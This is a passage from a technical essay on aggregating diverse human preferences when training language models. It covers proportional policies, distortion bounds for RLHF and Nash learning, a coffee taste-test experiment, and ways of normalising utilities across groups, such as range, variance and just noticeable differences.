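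Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried the method on a mixture of comparisons, some favouring helpful responses and others harmless ones. The jailbreak rate, which measures susceptibility to prompts that trick a language model into harmful answers, was 25.1% for a standard reward model trained on the mixture. Averaging the rewards from the set of models the method selected reduced it to 17.6%, and using the 10th percentile reduced it to 15.0%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to about 66%. The improvement looks useful, but combining the models' rewards into one score per response brings back the original problem that the rewards share no common unit or zero.

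### Probabilities in proportion to population

Kim and colleagues also start without labels, but they aim for one shared policy. They define a group as everyone with the same favourite response, and they want the policy to serve each favourite in proportion to the size of its group. A lottery over favourites that draws a person at random would achieve this exactly. (Social choice theorists call this procedure random dictatorship, though nobody dictates every decision.)

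Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to determine how many people rank each response first. If groups A and B are equally large, rank the responses in opposite orders and never make mistakes, every pair of responses splits 50–50. We would see the same splits if half the population ranked the responses z, x, y and the other half y, x, z, but x would then be nobody's favourite instead of the favourite of half the people.

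The comparisons do set an upper limit. If 60% of people prefer some rival to a response, then at most 40% can have that response as their favourite. Kim and colleagues find the tightest such limit for each response $s$ and serve the responses in proportion to these limits:

$$u(s) = \min_{t \ne s} P(s \succ t), \qquad \pi(s) = \frac{u(s)}{\sum_t u(t)}.$$

With only two responses, the limits equal the true shares and the policy is exactly proportional. In general, each favourite gets at least $1/\sum_t u(t)$ of its proportional share. In the example without mistakes, the three limits are each 0.5 and sum to 1.5, so x, y and z each get a third of the probability. For x and y, this is two-thirds of their proportional share of a half.

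The method also limits what a group can gain by lying. A group that makes up a share $w$ of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above $(1 + w)/2$. For a group of 20%, this worst-case limit is 60%. That is weak, but ordinary RLHF and Nash learning have no such limit.

Proportionality conflicts with majority rule, because a method that always picks the Condorcet winner gives no probability to the responses other people like best. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter $k$ and multiply each limit $u(s)$ by $e^{k\,u(s)}$ before normalising. Larger values of $k$ move the policy towards the response with the highest limit, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

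In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF and Nash learning recommended films that people preferred to a random one 78% and 77% of the time, against 60% for the proportional method. But RLHF and Nash learning gave some people's favourite films no chance of being recommended, whereas the proportional method gave every favourite at least 49% of its proportional share. The gap in preference rates was much smaller with a small language model and simulated preferences about writing style. The proportional method's responses beat the original model's 84.0% of the time, against 84.8% for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The minimum share rose from 38% to 50% for these preferences, but only from 13% to 14% for preferences about the level of expertise.

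As its designers acknowledge, the method considers only favourites, which can be a serious limitation. In the example, the method gives group A an average score of 1.67 and group B an average of 0.6. Always serving the compromise, z, would give them 2 and 0.8, so both groups would be better off.

### Averaging choices instead of scores

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey support their proposal to average choice probabilities with a theorem much like John Harsanyi's, but about choices instead of utilities. It shows that society's choice probabilities are a weighted average of the groups' if and only if society satisfies every linear statement about choice probabilities that holds for all the groups. For example, if every group is at least twice as likely to pick one option as another from the same menu, society must be too.

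In the example, equal weights give x 44%, z 32% and y 25% (rounded). The rule avoids Arrow's theorem by returning probabilities instead of a collective ranking. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey regard the theorem as a reason to let society choose at random. But A scores this lottery at 1.94 and B scores it at 0.50, so again both groups would prefer z for certain. The theorem requires society to respect agreement about how often to choose each option, which differs from agreement about which lottery is better.

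### Are these rules neutral?

A rule can pass the invariance test and still compare groups. The ordinary Borda rule gives each response two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. In the example, x gets two points from A and none from B, z gets one from each, and y gets none from A and two from B, so all three tie. When the choice moves from x to z, A loses one rank and B gains one, and the Borda rule treats these changes as equal. Someone who looked at the groups' own scales might object that the move lowers A's score by only a third of its range and raises B's by 80% of its range.

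Continuous Borda takes account of this difference, which is why it picks z. But it also assumes that overtaking another 1% of policies counts the same for A as for B, which is a comparison of units. Max-quantile compares levels, because it treats a group at 67% as worse off than a group at 80%. These assumptions may be reasonable, but someone has chosen them and the data can't confirm them. Ranking policies by volume also relies on the envy test's assumption about lotteries.

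Choice consistency can still affect the outcome too. The table compares the choices that the example's scores predict with what would happen if the groups had the same rankings but never chose erratically. The groups are equally large, and there is no KL penalty:

| Rule | With the predicted choices | With no erratic choices |
|---|---|---|
| Borda score | z, narrowly ahead of x | three-way tie |
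| Nash learning | x | any policy |
| Population-proportional | x 39%, z 36%, y 25% | a third each |
| Averaging choices | x 44%, z 32%, y 25% | x 50%, y 50% |

With the predicted choices, z has a Borda score of 0.572 and x has 0.566. If A's members kept the same preferences but chose twice as consistently, x would win by 0.614 to 0.560. If B's members chose twice as consistently instead, z would beat x in 55% of comparisons and Nash learning would choose z instead of x. So a rule that uses only choices can still give more influence to people who choose more consistently. The volume-based ranks avoid this, at least when a group's members all want the same things, because choice consistency multiplies all of the group's scores by the same number.

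The result also depends on which responses are listed. Halpern and colleagues warn that a language model often produces the same answer in many phrasings, and that the number of phrasings reflects how developers sample and filter responses as much as what people want. Suppose the list includes y′, a paraphrase of y that both groups like slightly less. A now ranks the responses x, z, y, y′ and B ranks them y, y′, z, x. If first place earns three points, second two, third one and last none, x and z get three points each, y gets four and y′ gets two. Y now wins instead of tying with x and z, although neither group has changed how it ranks those three. Because Bradley-Terry training tends to follow Borda scores, it can be sensitive to paraphrases in the same way. Developers can remove exact copies, but near-copies are harder to find.

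Group A could also respond by falsely ranking y below y′, which would tie all four responses at three points. Borda is said to have replied to this kind of objection that he intended his scheme for honest people.

Volume-based ranks are sensitive to copies for a similar reason. If the list includes an exact copy of y, random policies serve y or its copy more often than they served y alone. Compared with these policies, z looks better to A, whose rank for it rises from 67% to 89%, and worse to B, whose rank for it falls from 80% to 64%. The max-quantile policy, which served z 94% of the time and x the rest, now serves z 82% of the time and y the rest. Treating all policies as equally likely is a choice, and its results depend on how finely someone divides the responses. A developer could merge similar responses first, or compare policies with random variations on a reference policy, but either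 approach requires further decisions.

Someone still has to decide how much each group counts. Borda totals, majority margins and average choices all depend on whether every group or every person has equal weight. In the veto core, if A split into three identical groups, together they would hold three-quarters of the veto power and could block z, which they rank above only 67% of policies. Max-quantile gives the same result however often A splits, because it depends only on the lowest rank. But group size has no effect on it either, so a group of ten people has the same influence as a group of a million.

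## What is lost when strength of preference is ignored

Rules based on rankings or majorities can let a majority's mild preference override a minority's strong one. Suppose 75 people out of 100 slightly prefer response x to response y, and the other 25 find x painful and y helpful. A majority vote selects x because it doesn't take into account how much each person has at stake. If the 25 have much more at stake, y seems the better choice.

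Human error reduces this problem somewhat. People with a slight preference often pick the response they like less, while people with a strong preference rarely do, so noisy choices contain some information about strength. If everyone's utility is measured from 0 to 1 and β, their choice consistency, is 5, the 75 who prefer x by 0.2 choose it 73% of the time, and the 25 who prefer y by 1 choose it 99% of the time. Response x then wins 55% of all comparisons, instead of the 75% it would win without errors. It still wins the majority, even though its average utility is 0.10 lower than y's.

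### Why pooled comparisons hide average utility

Now consider a second population in which everybody prefers x, but only by 0.04:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 75% prefer x by 0.2, 25% prefer y by 1 | everyone prefers x by 0.04 |
| Comparisons that x wins | 55% | 55% |
| Average gain from serving x instead of y | −0.10 | +0.04 |

A developer who pools one comparison from each person sees 55% in both populations. Serving x is a mistake in the first population and correct in the second, and more data of this kind would only make the 55% estimate more precise.

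The pooled share does not determine the average gap because the logistic curve is not a straight line. A gap of 0.2 raises the chance of choosing x from 50% to 73%, or by 23 points. A gap of 1 is five times as large but raises the chance by only 49 points. Halpern and colleagues explain that the pooled share determines the average gap only if the curve is a straight line, even when there are only two responses.

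*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with summaries, in which β is effectively 1. A third of people score a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the scores for long and short. The last third score the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33, and the medium one averages 1. But the medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against either rival, so Nash learning and the Borda rule both choose it.

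### Measuring the loss

Distortion measures how much average utility a rule can lose in this way. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the idea for voting rules in 2006, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, applied it to training language models. Write $\bar u(\pi)$ for the average utility that people get from policy π. For one population, the loss is the ratio

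$$\frac{\max_{\pi'} \bar u(\pi')}{\bar u(\pi)}.$$

In the first population above, suppose everyone's less preferred response is worth 0. Then y averages 0.25 and x averages 0.15, so serving x gives a ratio of 1.67. A rule's distortion is the largest ratio it can produce in any population, given unlimited comparisons, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. If a KL limit keeps policies close to a reference policy, the best policy in the numerator must satisfy the same limit.

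Older work on distortion assumed that voters never make mistakes. The worst-case ratio then grows without limit as the number of options increases, even for the best rules that use lotteries. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, and find limits that don't depend on the number of responses:

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
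|---|---|---|
| Any rule, with one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Ordinary RLHF | at least about β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit |

These approximations are for large β. The exact figure for Nash learning is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

In the worst case, the best possible average utility is 1.08 times what Nash learning delivers when β is 1, and 2.53 times when β is 5. A higher β means people choose more consistently. If people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the ratio is 2.34. Nash learning then delivers at least 43% of the best possible average utility, which seems respectable for a worst case. The guarantee weakens as people choose more consistently, because fewer mistakes give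 less information about how strongly they feel.

### Where the guarantee comes from

To get from majorities to average utility, Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve with straight lines. Let $u$ be a person's utility for the policy's response and $v$ their utility for a rival. If both lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u - \big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,v.$$

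With β at 5, the right side is $1.25u - 0.493v$. There are two cases to check:

- If $u$ is at least $v$, the curve lies on or below its tangent at zero, so the left side is at most $1.25(u-v)$. Subtracting only $0.493v$ instead of $1.25v$ can't make this smaller.
- If $u$ is less than $v$, the curve lies on or below the straight line joining its values at −5 and 0, so the left side is at most $0.493(u-v)$. Replacing $0.493u$ with $1.25u$ can't make this smaller either.

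The right side is linear, so averaging it over people gives an expression in average utilities. Let the rival be the policy with the highest average utility. Nash learning wins at least half of the comparisons against any allowed policy, including this one, so the left side averages at least zero. Therefore

$$0 \le 1.25\,\bar u(\text{Nash}) - 0.493\,\bar u(\text{best}),$$

and the ratio is at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.53.

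With β at 5 and one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a response whose average utility is within a factor of 2.5 of the best. Suppose 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while 80% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special response averages 0.2 and the others 0.08, a ratio of 2.5. Yet every pair of responses splits almost 50–50 (exactly 50–50 if the minority is 19.9%). The comparisons therefore don't show which response is special, so a rule can only guess, and with a long list of responses it will usually guess wrong. Making the majority's utilities smaller, and shrinking the minority to keep the splits even, raises the ratio to as much as 2.53.

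### When ordinary RLHF does worse

Without a KL limit, ordinary RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda score, which measures how often a response beats a random alternative rather than the best one. To bound RLHF's loss, Gölz and colleagues have to use the inequality twice, which squares the factor, so with β at 5 the upper bound is 6.4 instead of 2.53.

A KL limit can make matters much worse. Suppose 97% of people value response a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other 3% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, and β is again 5. The majority almost always picks c over either rival, so its mild preference for a over b hardly affects the data, but the minority's strong preference for b does. Response b beats c 3.6% of the time and a beats c 3.2% of the time, so the reward model scores b above a.

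That would be harmless if the developer could serve c. But suppose the reference policy almost never produces c and splits its probability between a and b, and the KL limit is too tight for training to make c likely. Training then moves nearly all the probability to b, which averages 0.03, when a would have averaged 0.19, a ratio of about 6.5. If β is 10 and the majority values a at 0.1, a minority of 0.02% causes the same error, and the ratio is about 500. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the distortion has no upper limit, whatever β is, if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each comparison independently.

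These are constructed cases, and a later result makes them less alarming. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) traces the exponential growth in distortion to a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference policy produces. In the example, c dominates the comparisons, but the reference policy almost never produces it. If both sets of responses come from the same distribution, and the developer caps extreme reward scores before training the policy, the distortion is again at most proportional to β. So the choice of responses to compare may matter more than the choice between RLHF and Nash learning.

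### Guarantees for each group and a test on coffee

A high average over the whole population can still leave one group badly served. The groupwise algorithm that Brodkey and colleagues published in October 2026 also limits the distortion within each group. The benchmark for each group is the best average utility any single lottery could give it, and the worst-case ratio is the same as in the formula above.

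Their guarantee is much better for groups whose members largely agree. Suppose the members would average 0.90 if each received their own favourite, and 0.88 under the best single lottery for the group. With β at 5 and plenty of data, the algorithm loses at most 1.53 times the 0.02 difference, so the group averages at least 0.85. If all members share a favourite and the KL limit allows it, the distortion approaches 1. This is a good argument for defining groups by shared preferences.

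The test of the algorithm used data from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. 375 people were set aside to help choose the groups, which left 3,369. The six groups were everybody, people aged 45 or over, women, people with less coffee expertise, people with children, and people who work from home.

Each person's ratings determined one simulated comparison for the training data. The higher-rated coffee won, and a coin toss decided ties. The learning algorithms had no access to the ratings. The ratings of people left out of training were used to measure how well each policy did, with a rating $r$ converted to a utility of $(r-1)/4$, so a 1 was worth 0 and a 5 was worth 1.

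In each run, Brodkey and colleagues found the group with the highest distortion, and then averaged that figure over runs:

| Policy | Mean worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Group-based algorithm | 1.08 |
| All four coffees with equal probability | 1.12 |
| Same algorithm with everyone in one group | 1.25 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several of the smaller groups, so choosing a coffee at random protected the worst-off group better. The simulated choices contained no errors apart from ties. The theory gives no guarantee in that case, so the algorithm did better than the worst case suggests. With β at 4, the figures were similar, at 1.09 and 1.27.

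However, Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups after looking at some of the data, and deliberately included three whose tastes were opposed to those of the whole sample, so the benefit for typical groups may well be smaller.

Converting ratings to utilities also assumes that one step on the scale is worth the same to everybody. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models to individual raters, notes that some annotators compress a 0–100 scale, while others stretch it or start from a different baseline. In the coffee study, the utilities of someone who uses only 3 and 4 differ by at most 0.25, while those of someone who uses 1 and 5 differ by as much as 1, even if the two people care equally.

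Multiplying all of a group's utilities by the same number wouldn't change its distortion, because the multiplier cancels in the ratio, but moving the zero point would. If a group averages 0.5 and could have averaged 0.6, its distortion is 1.2. If a coffee rated 1 is worth half as much as a coffee rated 5, rather than nothing, the averages become 0.75 and 0.8, and the distortion falls to 1.07. Comparing these ratios to find the worst-off group therefore assumes that a rating of 1 means the same level of satisfaction in every group.

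### The comparison between people inside the benchmark

The theory has a similar assumption. Nash learning uses no common unit, but distortion judges it by average utility, which requires one.

Giving everyone the same β fixes the unit of utility. Placing every utility between 0 and 1 doesn't do this by itself, since one person's favourite could be worth 0.1 and another's 0.9. Gölz and colleagues point out that this restriction is weaker than older assumptions, such as requiring each person's utilities to sum to 1. With a common β, a person's gap in utility between two options is the log-odds of their choice divided by β, so the policy with the highest average utility also has the highest sum of raw Bradley-Terry scores. Distortion with a common β therefore measures how far a rule falls short of adding raw scores, a method that gives more weight to people who choose more consistently.

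An example with two equally large groups, A and B, shows how this affects the benchmark. Suppose the scores for x, z and y are 3, 2 and 0 in group A, and 0, 0.8 and 1 in group B. Suppose also that each group's worst response has utility 0 and that A's β is 3. The table gives average utilities for two values of B's β. Both values keep every utility between 0 and 1 and predict the same choices.

| | B's β is 3 | B's β is 1 |
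|---|---|---|
| Average utility of x | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average utility of z | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Average utility of y | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Ratio if the policy always serves x | 1 | 1.47 |

With no KL limit, Nash learning chooses x. This is the best possible policy if the groups have the same β, but z would have been better if B's members choose less consistently than A's.

The loss can also exceed the guarantee. Suppose half the population prefers x by 0.12 with a β of 5, and the other half prefers y by 1 with a β of 0.5. The first half chooses x 65% of the time and the second half chooses y 62% of the time, so x narrowly wins. If everyone's less preferred response is worth 0, x averages 0.06 and y averages 0.5. The ratio is 8.3, which exceeds the guarantee of 2.53 for a common β of 5. But we can't distinguish this case from the comparisons alone, because the second half would make the same choices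 if they had a β of 5 and preferred y by only 0.1, and then x would be the right choice.

The straight-line argument still gives a guarantee if we know the lowest and highest β in the population:

$$\frac{\bar u(\text{best})}{\bar u(\text{Nash})} \;\le\; \frac{\beta_{\max}/4}{\sigma(\beta_{\min}) - \tfrac12}.$$

For β values of 0.5 and 5, the bound is 10.2. When the lowest β is small, the bound is roughly the highest β divided by the lowest. A developer would therefore need outside evidence that groups don't differ too much in consistency. They might well differ. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats β as an annotator's level of commitment, which can depend on incentives. If B's annotators had less reason to be careful than A's, the common-β benchmark would count B's preferences as weaker.

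Guarantees made separately for each group are less vulnerable to differences in β. Each group's proof uses only its own members' choices, so if the groups don't overlap, β can differ between them as long as it is the same within each group. The developer can then promise each group a share of its own best outcome without knowing how group A's points compare with group B's. This doesn't settle what to do when both groups must receive the same policy.

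The zero point matters here too. Suppose the 75% in this section's first population valued x at 1 and y at 0.8, instead of at 0.2 and 0. They would make the same choices, but the ratio for serving x would fall from 1.67 to 1.13.

### What more information about annotators can add

Asking each person for two comparisons can distinguish populations that look identical when each person gives only one. Suppose that in each of two populations, 55% of people choose x over y when asked once. If people decide afresh when asked again, 40% of the first population might choose x both times, compared with 30% of the second. If they repeat their first answer, 55% of both populations choose x twice, and the second question adds no information.

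*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses pairs of comparisons from the same person to estimate how much people's gaps vary, then adjusts DPO to allow approximately for this variation. Halpern and colleagues describe stronger results under further assumptions about the structure of preferences. In that setting, two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, as can each person's pick of the best of three responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses. A ranking of three amounts to three comparisons known to come from one person.

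But a rule has to use these links. Gölz and colleagues prove that, even with several comparisons per person, the lower bound of about β/2 still applies to any rule that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other response by majority. Nash learning and the Borda rule are both such rules. If the minority in the earlier example were slightly smaller, the special response would lose in this way, although it would still have the highest average utility. Protecting a minority with strong preferences can therefore require serving a response that a majority rejects in favour of any alternative.

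Labels showing each annotator's type help more directly, because the developer can train a separate reward model for each type and average them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also considers doing this without reward models, by asking one person of every type about the same pair and keeping only unanimous answers. For two types whose score gaps between x and y are $d_A$ and $d_B$, the odds of a unanimous choice of x against a unanimous choice of y are

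$$\frac{\sigma(d_A)\,\sigma(d_B)}{\sigma(-d_A)\,\sigma(-d_B)} = e^{\,d_A + d_B}.$$

Unanimous answers are enough to estimate the sum of the gaps, but using only those answers wastes data, since groups A and B agree on x and y only 29% of the time. The paper proves that with more than three types, any training loss of this kind that finds the right policy has to discard every disagreement. In a test with three simulated types who wanted long, short and medium-length text, reward models trained on unanimous answers agreed with the true average 93.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for standard training on unlabelled comparisons.

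The paper also argues that averaging is the natural goal, because only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. That rules out maximin and products of raw rewards. However, the argument assumes that the steepness β of each type's logistic curve is known. If β can differ between types, a weighted sum also gives different rankings for different sets of rewards that fit the comparisons, as the change from x to z in the table shows.

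Type labels and repeated comparisons make estimates of $d_A$ and $d_B$ more accurate, but they don't reveal either type's β. In the example, $d_A$ is 3 and $d_B$ is −1, so the odds of a unanimous x are 7.4 to 1 whatever the values of β. If both types have a β of 3, x is better than y on average. If B's β is 1 instead, A gains exactly as much from x as B loses.

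## Attempts to construct a common unit

A developer needs an exchange rate between the groups' points to settle such cases. Suppose one of B's points is worth $c$ of A's. With the usual scores for x, z and y (3, 2 and 0 for A, and 0, 0.8 and 1 for B), the sum is highest for x if $c$ is below 1.25, for y if $c$ is above 10, and for z in between.

Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to set $c$. In most of them, $c$ adjusts automatically when someone rescales a group's scores, so the arbitrary scales don't matter. But each of these methods assumes that something is equal between the groups, and comparisons of responses can't show that it is.

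### Giving every group the same range

Range normalisation rescales each group's scores so that its worst response gets 0 and its best gets 1. Relative utilitarianism then adds the rescaled scores. A's scores become 1, 0.67 and 0, and B's stay as they are, so z has the highest total, at 1.47, against 1 each for x and y. This amounts to setting $c$ to 3, because A's range is three times B's. Multiplying B's scores by five would also make B's range five times as wide, so the result would be the same.

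The range depends on which responses are on the list, though. Suppose we add a response w that A scores at 0 and B scores at −9:

| | x | z | y | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with or without w | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| B, without w | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | |
| Total without w | 1 | 1.47 | 1 | |
| B, with w | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with w | 1.90 | 1.65 | 1 | 0 |

Now x wins, although neither group has changed its mind about x, y or z. B's range has grown from 1 to 10, so its normalised gap between x and z has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.08. B is worse off for admitting how much it hates w, since z would still have won if B's members had pretended that w was no worse than x. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about an early stage of the variance work discussed below, every normalisation that respects Pareto efficiency and has no dictator depends on irrelevant alternatives and rewards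 some lies.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, accept the dependence on other options. They argue that evidence about how strongly someone prefers one option to another has to come from comparing both with further options, so Arrow's independence condition must be dropped. They then show that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms, applied to preferences over lotteries.

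Some options remain irrelevant under their axioms. *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives a simpler derivation and calls an option redundant if everyone regards it as equivalent to a lottery over the others. If both groups found a new response as good as a coin toss between x and y, adding it would change neither group's range. Response w is not redundant, because B ranks it below every lottery over the other three responses.

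Börgers and Choo also point out that the rule can jump. Suppose one person's normalised utilities for three options are 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and another's are 0, 0.5 − ε/2 and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + ε/2 and 1. The middle option comes first if ε is slightly positive, ties if ε is zero and comes last if ε is slightly negative. So when two groups are almost exactly opposed, tiny errors in their scores can decide whether a compromise ranks first or last. (The totals are then nearly equal, so by the rule's own measure a mistake costs little.)

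Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, are unusually open about why one group's full range should count as much as another's. They measure how strongly a person prefers one lottery to another by the equivalent change in the chance of getting that person's best outcome instead of the worst. If A's scores reflect how it ranks lotteries, its preference for x over z has strength 1/3, the gap between the normalised scores of x and z. Under their impartiality axiom, if two people have opposite and equally strong preferences between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent, the lotteries are equally good for society.

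Harsanyi's premises lead to a weighted sum but leave the weights open, and the axiom closes that gap in one step. Take two lotteries where A gains $d$ and B loses $d$. The axiom makes them equally good, so

$$w_A d - w_B d = 0,$$

and the weights must be equal. Karni and Weymark say plainly that this treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being, even if they don't. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who in 1938 called equal capacity an ethical principle and not a scientific finding. That seems the right way to defend range normalisation. A developer can adopt it to give the groups equal standing, but can't cite it as evidence that B has as much at stake as A.

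### Giving every group the same variance

The range depends on only two responses, and they are extreme ones, where a reward model is probably least reliable. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue tentatively for equalising the variance instead. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so every response counts. If $D$ is a distribution over responses, then

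$$V_g = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\big(r_g(s) - \bar r_g\big)^2\Big], \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{V_A}{V_B}},$$

where $\bar r_g$ is group $g$'s average score. The result depends on $D$:

| Distribution over responses | $c$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| x, z and y equally often | 2.9 | z |
| The same, but with w 0.1% of the time | 2.4 | z |
| The same, but with w 1% of the time | 1.2 | x |
| x 2%, z 49%, y 49% | 6.4 | z |

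A rare response now has a limited effect, whereas under range normalisation w changes the choice however rare it is. But w still changes the choice once it makes up about 0.9% of responses. In the last row, x is rare and B gives z and y nearly the same score, so B's variance is small and each of its points counts for more.

The main application MacAskill and his co-authors have in mind is moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to weigh the theories against each other. They argue against range normalisation with the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. On the utilitarian theory, value is bounded between ten billion lives of agony and ten billion happy lives. If the two theories have equal ranges, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion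 people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie is therefore not permitted to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even though she is nearly certain that she should.

The absolutist theory gets this power because it puts almost every act at the top or the bottom of its scale. A group that judges every response either acceptable or unacceptable would have the same advantage over a group that makes finer distinctions and reserves extreme scores for rare cases. Equalising the variance reduces this advantage.

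It still requires someone to choose $D$. For moral theories, the paper proposes using a person's most basic prior beliefs about which options they might face. For a language model, an obvious choice is the reference policy's distribution of responses, which a developer can sample from. But then how much each group counts depends partly on which responses the reference policy tends to produce.

Scores can be normalised separately for each decision, which the paper calls the narrow approach, or once across all decisions, the broad approach. The narrow approach can lead to the same cycles as majority voting, because with only two options it makes the gap between them the same size for every group. It also treats every prompt as equally important to every group. If B cares a great deal about replies to grieving people and hardly at all about recipes, the narrow approach would erase that difference.

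MacAskill and his co-authors therefore prefer the broad approach, but they concede that it is hard to apply because people rarely know where an option falls among all the options they might ever face. A developer could apply it more easily by sampling many prompts, measuring the variance of each group's scores within each prompt, and averaging those variances for each group. Measuring within prompts also removes each prompt's arbitrary zero. The method still assumes that a one-point difference in a group's scores means the same on every prompt.

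Another problem, which Gustafsson raises in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, is that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person has any confidence in. A developer who used it prompt after prompt could presumably end up with a policy that every group likes less than some alternative.

The argument for equal variance rests on what the paper calls the principle of equal say, that theories in which a person has equal confidence should have equal influence on decisions. The principle is attractive for groups of people because it resembles giving everyone one vote. But like one vote each, equal variance hides the difference if B really does care more than A across the whole range of prompts.

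### Counting just noticeable differences

An older proposal uses the just noticeable difference as its unit. This is the smallest change in something, such as a weight, that a person detects with a fixed probability, typically 75%. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth suggested counting all barely perceivable increases in pleasure as equal, across people and kinds of pleasure. Yew-Kwang Ng derived a version of this rule from axioms in 1975. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) derive it from a simpler axiom in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*.

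They begin with an observation by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Hardly anyone can taste the difference between a cup of coffee with $n$ grains of sugar and one with $n+1$, but most people care whether it has none or a spoonful. In Luce's model, person $i$ prefers $s$ to $t$ only if

$$u_i(s) - u_i(t) > \delta_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the person's threshold. Multiplying $u_i$ and $\delta_i$ by the same number leaves every choice unchanged, so we can divide both by $\delta_i$ and measure everybody's utility in thresholds.

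The Consistency axiom then connects society's preferences to each person's. Society has a utility function $u_0$ and a threshold $\delta_0$ of its own. Suppose person $i$ might receive $s$ or $t$, and everyone else's outcome, written $o_{-i}$, stays exactly the same. The axiom requires that

$$(o_{-i}, s) \succ_0 (o_{-i}, t) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad s \succ_i t.$$

One direction of this condition is hard to reject. If only person $i$ is affected and $i$ prefers $s$ to $t$, society should too. The other direction is stronger, because it makes society no more sensitive than the person concerned. If $i$ can't tell $s$ from $t$, society must treat the difference as negligible.

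Together, the two directions fix the weights. If $i$'s utility rises by exactly $\delta_i$, the improvement is right at the edge of what $i$ notices, so it must also be right at the edge of what society notices, and $u_0$ rises by $\delta_0$. This holds for every person from any starting point. For outcomes that differ by whole numbers of thresholds, it follows that

$$u_0 = \text{constant} + \sum_i \frac{\delta_0}{\delta_i}\,u_i.$$

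The axiom leads to a weighted sum of people's utilities, even though addition is not part of the axiom. Each person's weight is inversely proportional to their threshold.

Ng's more demanding axiom requires society to prefer an option if at least half of the people prefer it and nobody prefers the alternative. Argenziano and Gilboa object that, with two people, society would then have to prefer taking one cent from someone who doesn't notice and giving it to someone who does, which feels like deception. Their own axiom avoids this because it applies only when everyone else's outcome stays the same.

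Adding raw Bradley-Terry scores comes very close to Edgeworth's rule. A member of any group chooses the better of two responses 75% of the time when the gap is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 points. Every group's raw scale therefore has the same number of points per just noticeable difference, and $c$ is 1. The total is 2.7 of these differences for x and 2.5 for z, so x wins. Another threshold, such as 90%, would give the same ranking. This is a serious argument for the raw sum, though most developers who add raw scores probably don't have it in mind.

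Argenziano and Gilboa support the argument with cases where noticing more seems to go with needing more. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres between a parking space and the entrance, while another driver may not. A poor person notices the loss of $100 more than a rich person does. But they also give a case against it, in which a wine connoisseur and a novice have to share a fine bottle and an ordinary one. The rule gives the fine bottle to the connoisseur, who may have developed a refined palate only because they were rich. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the novice could learn to appreciate good wine, and that society should count the differences people will notice in the future. This helps with wine, but a developer could hardly estimate how B's tastes in responses would develop.

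The axiom also fits a shared policy poorly. It involves changing one person's outcome while everyone else's stays fixed, which a developer who serves everyone the same response can't do.

The defence is weakest when the noise in a group's labels comes from disagreement among its members. A group that splits 75 to 25 gets a gap of 1.10, which looks like one just noticeable difference, although every member may easily tell the responses apart. A 99 to 1 split would give a gap of 4.2 such differences, even if nobody had become more perceptive. Careless clicking causes a similar problem, because an annotator in a hurry may notice a difference and still press the wrong button.

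A developer could try to separate these causes by asking the same people the same questions several times. Someone who keeps changing their answer may be close to their threshold, while two people who consistently give opposite answers simply disagree. The rule could then apply to individuals, as Edgeworth intended. Whether a just noticeable difference matters equally to everyone would remain an ethical question, and Argenziano and Gilboa agree that the rule needs some assumption of this kind.

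### A unit that everyone can receive

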